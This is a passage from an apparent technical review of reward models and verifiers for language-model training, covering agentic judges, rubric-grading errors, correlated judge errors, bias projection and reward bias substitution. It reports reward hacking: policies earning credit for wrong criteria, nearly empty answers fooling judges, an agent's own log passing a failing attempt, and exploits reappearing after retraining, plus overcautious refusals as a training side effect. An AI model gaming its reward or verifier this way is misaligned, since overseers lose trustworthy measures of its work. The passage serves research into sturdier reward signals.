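The paper's headline result is the verifier's 25-point lead over the preference model on MATH500, but the process reward model is a tougher comparison because it specializes in mathematics. The process reward model scores higher than the verifier on GSM8K and is two problems behind on AIME, which has only 30 problems. The verifier's criticism also helped a model revise its solutions. After three rounds, accuracy on MATH500 reached 89.8%, compared with 84.8% with criticism from the base model. On AIME, however,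 accuracy peaked at 40% after one round and then fell to 33%.

Training on mathematics carried over to other subjects, which is the more important result for the idea of a general judge. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the verifier scored 70.9% and the base model 57.1%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they scored 66.0% and 40.0%. Python accounts for only part of the improvement, since the verifier ran code just 1.6 times per solution on average and beat the base model even without code. The verifier used more than three times as many tokens as the base model and took nearly three times as long.

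*Agent-as-a-Verifier*, from November 2026, goes further by dividing the judge's work among six roles, all played by language models:

1. An extractor turns the record of a completed task into a set of linked claims. It does this before any check runs, so the results can't influence which claims it picks.
2. A compiler writes the conditions that each claim must meet. For the final outcome, it sees only the task and information about the starting state, which prevents the agent under review from substituting an easier goal.
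3. A critic looks for a case in which every condition holds but the claim is false, or in which the claim is true but a condition fails. The system then repairs the conditions.
4. An oracle proposes a way to test each condition.
5. An executor runs the test.
6. A judger reviews whether the test was adequate and properly run, and can order another attempt.

An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict ranging from "refuted" to "verified". None of the six models can award a pass. A test that crashes counts as no evidence, and the agent's own log doesn't count as proof that the delivered files meet a condition.

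The main test used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. On 36 tasks some attempts had passed and others had failed, so the choice of attempt mattered. The system ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of these tasks, while a judge that used the same underlying model to give numerical scores did so on 24. Ties for first place counted as successes, which may have favored the system's coarser scale.

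The system can also check an agent's claims while the agent is still working. This raised the number of solved tasks from 8 to 11 out of 12 on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), from 63 to 73 out of 87 on Terminal-Bench, and from 37 to 45 out of 50 on CyberGym (finding software vulnerabilities). It also made the work about ten times slower. Each task had only one run per condition. Some of the gain may also come from the extra time, since the system sent the agent back to work up to three times on the first two benchmarks.

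A general judge can find a failure that nobody had built a check for. In one case, the task was to write a fast function that computes a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector. A submitted solution had passed the benchmark's tests, which used only one random matrix of each size. The judge tried 4,083 matrices and found a two-by-two matrix, with entries of very different magnitudes, for which rounding made the eigenvector wrong. It saved the matrix so that anyone could repeat the test.

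The system's six misses in the Terminal-Bench test had three causes. In two, it verified a failing attempt using evidence that the agent itself had left behind. In two others, it read a clause of the task too literally and refuted the only correct attempt. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image model that was unavailable.

### One judge with many resources

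A general judge can use specialized checks rather than replace them. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge a "skill", which is a set of instructions with files and tools that the judge opens only when needed. The files include rubrics, reference answers and checklists, and the tools include a Python sandbox and a program that looks for exact matches. The skill also includes rules for resolving conflicts, such as which kind of evidence takes priority. The judge works out which criteria apply, consults the relevant resources, and records an observation and a mark for each criterion before deciding.

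With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, the skill raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 83.9% to 86.2%. Adding resources prepared for each example, such as specific constraints, raised it to 89.1%. The gains depended on how the skill organized its resources. Pasting general resources into the prompt lowered accuracy to 81.0%, and giving the judge Python without the skill left it at 83.6%.

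Chen and colleagues also reran RewardAgent with the same 27-billion-parameter model. It averaged 76.3%, lower than the model scored as a plain judge. This favors a single judge over a preference score with two added checks, although RewardAgent's checks were not designed for the code, math and safety questions in these benchmarks. But without resources prepared for each example, the elaborate judge scored barely higher than Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference model that averaged 85.6% and needs much less computation.

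The skill also helped the judge choose among ten responses, most clearly on IFEval's instructions and HumanEval+'s programming problems. A model trained to follow instructions, with the judge using this skill as the reward, scored 45.9 on average, compared with 44.7 for one trained with VerIF's combination of code and a reasoning model.

Yue and colleagues replace the rubrics that had misled their judges with skills, which are sets of instructions for judging a particular domain. Their method generates several judging procedures from 100 examples in the domain, keeps those that work best and adds principles for particular situations. The judge then uses the same skill for every prompt in that domain. With skills, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 57.0% to 70.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 68.3% to 86.8% for the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The stronger model improved on factuality (69.1% to 84.4%),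 mathematics (70.7% to 84.7%) and especially safety (68.0% to 96.4%). The 100 examples came from the benchmark, so the judges may partly have learned its conventions.

### How judges misapply a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions using rubric rewards. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same responses against the same rubrics. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows each judge's errors before training, relative to the panel's majority vote.

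| Judge | Domain | Agreed with panel | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These are shares of all criteria. The wrongly accepted criteria would make up a larger share of just the criteria the panel rejected.

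Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and counted those that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of what the policy was newly getting credit for was wrong in the panel's view. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth under the weak judge in medicine, so a larger policy does not avoid the problem. (Some other faulty judges have caused training to collapse altogether.)

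The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size:

- The response met only part of the criterion (36.0%). For example, a criterion might require a drug's dose and its maximum daily amount, and the judge gives credit for the dose alone.
- The judge filled in something that the response left unsaid (34.6%).
- The judge accepted something related but different, such as a general mention of side effects where the criterion named a specific one (29.4%).

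The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The panel is also imperfect. On a separate set of responses marked by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, so the panel may be wrong when the two disagree.

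### What a rubric leaves out

Better grading can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with the strong judge in medicine, then had the panel's models compare its responses with the original model's. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

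The weights in the rubrics may explain the decline. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on whether the content was true or on the absence of something undesirable. After training, responses met 42.5% of the first kind of criterion, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the second kind, down slightly from 51.6%. They also became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the weights would prevent the decline. The imbalance is not limited to rubrics written by language models, since physicians' rubrics in HealthBench put 76% of their weight on what a response should contain.

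Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. A rubric's author also has to foresee failures, which weakens the claim that a rubric covers unforeseen ones. For example, flattery or unsafe advice doesn't lower an answer's score unless some criterion penalizes it.

### Shared blind spots and empty answers

Adding more judges seems like an obvious remedy for individual errors, but it helps little if they all make the same ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cite a finding that nine judges are worth about two independent votes. It comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as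 correct. The number of effective votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors were independent, φ would be 0 and nine judges would count as nine. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

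All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Most of the tests concerned sentence relations, and many of the judges were models from 2024 and 2025. But on response pairs from RewardBench, the panel was also worth only about two independent votes. The three panel members in Mahmoud and colleagues' study may likewise have missed errors they share with the training judge.

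Some judges make the much cruder error of accepting responses with no content at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges such responses along with the question and the reference answer. On a dataset covering many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted an average of 66.2% as correct across ten such responses, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4% and GPT-4o 10.4%. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.7%, though both had higher rates on some other responses and datasets. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and having the judge reason first or take a majority vote did not reliably prevent the error.

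Retraining worked much better. The researchers added 20,000 nearly empty responses, labeled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost no empty responses, including kinds they had not seen in training, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human judgments. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) found that some small open judges still accepted certain empty answers on more than 60% of math problems. A specialized verifier accepted almost none, and a 2026 Qwen model accepted essentially one.

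### How defenders would repair the judge

Defenders can reply that many of these failures come from weak judges and judges are improving. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But Gupta and Joshi cite a test on the harder half of disputed rubric items in which 18 judges had balanced accuracies from 55.65% to 84.81%, where guessing would give 50%.

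Another remedy is to write the criteria from a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them. Reference answers should reduce the number of facts missing from a rubric, but they give little indication of which mistakes to penalize. Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from a collection that a model had written from reference responses, and 90% of the weight was still on what to include.

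Tools are the best answer to shared blind spots because a program's output does not depend on what a model believes. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* found the faulty eigenvector function this way. But the model still chooses what to run, and misreading the task can affect every later step, as in the two cases where the system refuted a correct attempt.

It is also unclear how well agentic verifiers would work as rewards. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found no training studies of agentic verification. Skill-RM's instruction-following experiment comes close, but its gains were small. Speed is another obstacle. A tenfold slowdown may be acceptable for one important task, but Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs sampled 16 responses to every prompt and had to score each one.

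## The case for correcting the reward model itself

RewardAgent adds checks to outweigh the reward model's errors, and a general judge replaces its score. A third option is to correct the score. Some failures occur because the reward model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as the length of an answer or a phrase like "I'm not sure". A verifier has no obvious criterion to check in these cases, since neither a long answer nor a hesitant one is wrong in itself. Making the reward model ignore the feature removes the cause of the error. It also adds almost no computation to scoring a response, whereas agentic verifiers make scoring many times slower.

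Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is a strong model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older, much weaker one from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa.

### Projecting a bias out of the score

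A reward model first turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and its last layer then computes the score from them. The correction goes between these two stages:

1. Collect two sets of responses that differ in one feature. For length, these are long and short correct answers to the same questions.
2. Run both sets through the reward model and record the activations just before the last layer.
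3. Average the activations of each set and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, p, that points from "short" to "long".
4. Whenever the model scores a new response, subtract the part of its activations that lies along p, then compute the score as usual.

If h stands for the activations of the new response, the corrected activations are

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

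The dot product p · h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, which Fein and colleagues used in all but one experiment, the correction removes the entire component of h along p.

Suppose a model has only two activations and computes its score as 2h₁ + h₂. Long answers average (5, 6) and short ones (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its magnitude, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). A short correct answer with activations (4, 2) scores 10, while a long wrong answer with activations (4, 4) scores 12. The correct answer's component along p is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, and subtracting 4.0 times p leaves (1.6, −1.2), which scores 2.0. The wrong answer's component is 5.6, and subtracting 5.6 times p leaves (0.64, −0.48), which scores 0.8, so the correct answer now scores higher. With α = 0.5, only half of each component is subtracted, and the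 wrong answer still scores higher, at 6.4 to 6.0.

The reward model needs no retraining, and about 500 examples from most datasets were enough to find a direction.

### Length, hesitation and the order of options

To measure length bias, the researchers took school math problems from GSM8K and gave each reward model a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length, about 180 words. They then replaced the correct answer with a padded version of about 480 words. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one.

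| Reward model | Short correct answer, before → after correction | Long correct answer, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa shows the familiar bias toward longer answers. The four newer models are biased against them, probably because their developers curated the training data to stop the models from rewarding length. These models often ranked a padded correct answer below a wrong one, which goes beyond a reasonable penalty for padding. The correction closed most of the gap for three of them but did little for Skywork-Llama-8B.

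The results are more mixed outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, all five models tended to give longer responses higher scores. The correction cut DeBERTa's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07, but it raised AllenAI's from 0.37 to 0.44. That increase may be a repair, if the model had been undervaluing long answers, or it may be a new bias, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

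Hesitation had a larger effect. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models chose it over a plainly stated wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. After correction, the effect was within four points of zero for every model.

Before correction, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always scored the plain wording of a correct answer above the hesitant wording on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, whether or not it could pick out the right answer itself. After correction, it scored the plain wording higher 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% of the time on those it got wrong. The activations evidently held some information about how reliable the model's judgment was, and the bias had been hiding it. A drawback is that the corrected model now sometimes scores a needlessly hesitant answer higher.

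Removing too much can destroy such information. In the one experiment that varied the correction strength α, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it could identify the right answer. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left it unchanged. A developer therefore has to tune the strength for each model.

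The order of the answer options also affected accuracy. When a prompt listed the possible answers in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on math questions differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. The correction reduced this gap only to 19 points. It worked much better on DeBERTa, where the gap fell from 37 points to 9.

### What the correction costs and gains

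Removing the length direction lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Most of the loss came from DeBERTa and the AllenAI model, which each dropped about two points, while the two larger Skywork models were unaffected. Fein and colleagues concluded that the correction does not significantly degrade the models, but their statistical test ruled out only a loss of five points or more.

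The gains in best-of-n sampling were also small. With 64 answers to each GSM8K question, mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points, and the other models' scores had hardly depended on length in this test before the correction.

For AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the researchers computed a new length direction from responses to similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. A judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected model's selections in 51% to 54% of comparisons for four reward models, but in only 46% for AllenAI's. The correction takes little compute and is mostly harmless, but a developer should test it on the intended model and task before relying on it.

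Correcting a reward model also requires deciding which biases to remove, and *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. It prepares corrections to the last layer's weights for seven features, including length, formatting and confidence. Given a new set of responses, it measures how strongly the scores vary with each feature and how much each correction would change the scores, then applies up to four corrections, all without knowing which responses are better. Across five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% after further training on augmented preference data.

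The correction also helped in reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3-4B with the uncorrected reward model lengthened its responses from 274 to 331 words on average. With the corrected reward model, they grew only to 285 words, and a separate judge rated their quality slightly higher.

Other methods intervene deeper in the network. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suppresses internal features that respond to style, which raised accuracy on the same hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons associated with five types of bias, including length and the overlap in wording between prompt and response.

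### Biases that one direction does not capture

Fein and colleagues divide biases into low-complexity ones, which a single projection can largely remove, and high-complexity ones, which are harder to remove this way. They put length, hesitation and position in the first group. The second group includes sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For sycophancy, the projection could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without other losses.

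Measuring a preference for a model's style takes some care, because a fluent response is likely under any language model. For each response y to a prompt x, the researchers computed how likely model m was to write it, relative to other models:

Δs_m = s_m(y | x) − median of s over the other models, where s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes)

A high value means the response is more typical of m than of the other models. They correlated this value with the reward over 4,800 responses, using ten language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute size, but all five reward models favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The highest correlation accounts for about 14% of the variance in how that reward model ranked the responses. Some of this preference may be deserved, since responses that resemble a better model's may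 be better, and the measure does not separate style from quality.

To test the division further, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell two contrasting sets apart, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They scored each classifier by AUC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. For length in the AllenAI model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held almost all the information the classifier could use. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so even length can occupy more than one direction. For sycophancy, even the first classifier did poorly, with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.77.

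The result for style is harder to interpret. The first classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.85, and the second between 0.53 and 0.62. These scores are similar to those for position in the two models where position was hardest to detect, so the two groups are less distinct than you would expect from their names.

### Training the bias out

Projection assumes that a bias lies along a straight line in the activations. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, drop this assumption and remove the bias during training. Their objective uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, which is zero if it reveals nothing. They maximize

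I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(predicted preference; b)

where b is a label for the bias, such as whether the chosen response is the longer one. The first term rewards the model for using the content of the responses, and the second penalizes it for predictions that depend on b.

Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training already raises a lower bound on the first. For the second, a small neural network predicts b from the difference between the two responses' activations. The penalty is the log probability it gives to the true label, minus the average log probability it gives to the labels of all pairs in the batch. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half the pairs. If the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 each time, the penalty is ln 0.9 − (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2, or about 1.10. If it can do no better than chance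 and gives each label a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the network's predictions and changing the reward model so that the network can't predict b.

This can remove curved relationships that a projection would miss. But every training pair needs a bias label, and the developer has to retrain the reward model, which took 67 minutes instead of 50 in the researchers' setup.

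The new method modestly reduced the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench, from 0.533 to 0.468. It had a much stronger effect on formatting bias. After training on data with a few planted preferences for bold text and lists, an ordinary reward model favored the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. The new method brought both rates close to the ideal 50%.

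The length-corrected reward model also produced better policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks after reinforcement learning with it, compared with 63.3% with an earlier Skywork reward model. Subtracting a small amount of reward for each token instead gave 61.4%, below the model's score of 62.8% before training.

Overcorrection is a risk here too. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced it from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy ones, where the better answer also has the more elaborate style.

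### What correction cannot reach

These methods suit failures in which the reward model has the right information but also gives weight to something else. They can correct for length, formatting, hesitation and, less reliably, the order of options. They cannot supply information that the model lacks. A projection only discards part of the activations, so if the model represents no difference between a working program and a broken one, the two will still get the same score.

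DeBERTa's 83.7% accuracy on long correct answers looked like skill at mathematics, but it fell to 46.6% once the length direction was removed. The model had been choosing the longer answer, and correcting for length did not reveal any underlying knowledge of mathematics.

The same limit appears with code. On the hard code comparisons in RM-Bench, *BiasReducer* raised mean accuracy from 32.4% to 43.7%. A model with no style bias and no understanding of code would score 50%, so removing bias could explain the whole improvement. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, accuracy on all of RM-Bench's code comparisons was 53.7% with ordinary training and 53.1% after length debiasing.

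In the Schrödinger's cat example, perfect length correction might remove the extra credit for the closing clause about paradox, but the correct answer would then lead the wrong one by only about 0.01. Widening that margin requires better training data or a check against a source. Likewise, whether a program runs or a date is right depends on facts outside the response, so the dependable way to check is to run the program or look up the date.

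Correcting the known biases also leaves a policy free to find others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model to resist the exploits that a policy had discovered. A policy trained with the new version still ended up raising its reward, mostly through different exploits, while its performance on a separate benchmark declined. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one bias can even strengthen another.

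## The case that no fixed set of verifiers is enough

Separate verifiers, a general judge and a corrected reward model all require a developer to list the failures, address each one and then keep the reward unchanged while the policy trains. Two papers from 2026 argue that this won't work for long. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can push the policy toward another, and that the usual tests can't reveal the change. The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that any verifier becomes unreliable once the policy is strong enough.

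### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues call their effect reward bias substitution. To produce it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, for 600 steps of GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty for length:

reward = preference score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained with four random seeds at each strength, for 12 runs in all. With λ at 8, cutting 100 tokens from a response adds 8 points to its reward.

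The researchers then tested the trained models on new prompts. For open questions, they used 1,000 items from TriviaQA, and the model had to give an answer and the probability that it was correct. The table shows averages over the four seeds.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
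| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence on open questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (typical gap between confidence and accuracy) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But at the highest penalty strength (λ = 8), the model got only 41% of the open questions right, with a stated confidence of 84%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Results varied a lot between seeds, but the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 (29% to 52%) is still below the interval without a penalty (53% to 58%). At λ = 4, the signs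 of overconfidence were at or near the edge of statistical significance.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that reward models favor confident wording over hedged wording. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the policy then gets more reward for sounding sure. They did not test this directly, for example by measuring whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's more confident responses. The gap between average confidence and accuracy also widened by 19 points, and 15 of those came from a fall in accuracy, which a preference for confident wording doesn't obviously explain. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty on one feature can do unexpected harm elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the cause. It also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

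The harm may appear in a different place with other models. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Response quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals, although the evidence for this was examples rather than measurements. The Skywork reward model also has other biases that a policy could exploit. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), which Lamparth and colleagues also cite, tested 17 attributes and found 10 that this model rewarded but a strong language model judge disfavored. These included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials.

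### Why a fixed set of responses can mislead

Developers usually test a correction by scoring a fixed set of responses before and after it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can give the same result whether the correction removed a bias, moved it or went too far. A small example based on their proof shows how.

Suppose each response has a length L, a confidence level C and a true quality Q, all measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. People want only Q, but the reward model's score is L + C + Q. The correction removes L and leaves C + Q.

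Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact solution. If p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing response y, the fully trained policy writes it with probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

With β = 1 and normally distributed features, rewarding a feature raises its own average by 1. It also shifts the average of every other feature by that feature's correlation with the rewarded one. Suppose the starting model's longer responses tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, and the original reward favors both length and confidence. Rewarding confidence raises it by 1, but rewarding length lowers it by 0.5, so confidence rises by only 0.5. Correcting for length removes that decrease, so confidence rises by 1 even though the correction leaves the reward for confidence unchanged.

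The table shows the effect of the same correction on four starting models. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in all four. Each arrow goes from the policy trained on the original reward to the policy trained on the corrected reward.

| What the correction did | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
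| Removed the bias | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Raised quality but also confidence | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 → −1 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Moved the bias to confidence | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 → −0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 |
| Overcorrected | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 |

Length falls by exactly 1 in every row, so the correction always seems to have worked. Scoring a benchmark of responses written by other models wouldn't help the developer tell the rows apart. The two reward functions and the benchmark are the same in all four rows, so every test result is the same, including ranking accuracy and the correlation between score and length. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every benchmark response, because the rows differ only in how the features are correlated in the starting model's own writing. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench have this limit, since both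 use fixed responses.

The developer can tell the four cases apart by measuring the trained policies' own responses. They compare the policies trained on the original and corrected rewards for changes in quality and in each unwanted feature that the correction did not target. If quality rises and those features don't change, the correction succeeded. If quality falls and confidence changes, the bias has moved to confidence. If quality falls and none of those features changes, the correction went too far. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are sufficient, but this follows almost directly from their definitions of the outcomes. The practical difficulty is getting a trustworthy measure of quality and a good list of features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with two starting models of different origins. Even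 then, a clean result only rules out a shift to the features on the list.

The theory rests on several assumptions:

- The policy answers in a single turn, and training reaches the exact optimum given by the formula.
- Rewards and features stay within finite limits. The normal distributions in the example satisfy this once extreme values are cut off.
- No feature on the list duplicates the others, and each one can vary while the rest stay fixed.
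- The feature that the correction targets is spurious, meaning that it adds no information about quality once you know the prompt and the other features.

Length often violates the last assumption, because a longer answer can be more informative. The method also compares only averages, so it misses a change that makes some responses much more confident and others much less.

The impossibility result also requires the benchmark's responses to differ from the starting model's. If the starting model wrote them, a developer who knows β can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model rarely wrote.

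### What published corrections leave unmeasured

A test can mislead even without any training. Lamparth and colleagues reran a correction from *Post-Hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang et al., 2025), which fits a curve to the relation between length and score and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, with the responses to all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and four of the five models now favored shorter responses. The effects on the selected answers were mostly small. The largest was a drop in accuracy on GSM8K's math problems from 71.5% to 67.9% with the AllenAI reward model.

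The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it to another feature. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For example, the projection method of Fein and colleagues made selections worse with the AllenAI reward model. Twelve showed better results from the policy but did not measure enough other features. Thirteen, including the training method of Li and colleagues, did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's responses. The corrections may still have worked. Srivastava and colleagues (2026), for example, found that the responses selected by their corrected reward model refused harmless prompts more often by at most 0.7 percentage points.

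A length penalty could also push a model toward sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that a language model judge marked as endorsing the poster's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), so a length penalty might favor them.

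But the link depends on how you measure sycophancy. The dataset also contains a separate verdict from each model on whether the author was at fault. Answers from models that sided with the author were only 15 characters shorter, and the interval included zero. Sycophancy did not increase significantly in the length penalty experiment either, though Lamparth and colleagues point out that the model already gave in to objections so often that there was little room for an increase. That experiment also tested for a different kind of sycophancy, abandoning correct answers rather than endorsing bad behavior. A correlation between two faults indicates how training could change the policy, but the actual change may be different.

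### Whether checks of correctness have the same problem

The theory is about making a reward depend less on something people don't value, whereas a correctness check adds reward for something they do value. In the worked example, a perfect quality check would add another Q to the score. This would raise average quality by 1 with all four starting models, whatever the correlations, though length might also change.

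Real checks are imperfect, and the same formula shows when they help. Adding a small reward for passing a check changes average quality in proportion to the covariance between passing and quality, measured over the policy's current responses to each prompt. If the responses that pass tend to be better, quality rises. If every response passes, the check has no effect. If responses pass mainly by neglecting something else, quality falls. A fixed check can therefore start out useful and become harmful as the policy's responses change.

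Training on constraints produced the harmful case for Yoon and colleagues, whose models met more constraints but answered the underlying requests less well. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric rewards made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), an older paper that Lamparth and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing a set of verifiers because it used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving more weight to relevance shortened the responses and lowered the other two scores. All three qualities remained in the reward, so this may be an ordinary conflict between goals rather than a bias that moved.

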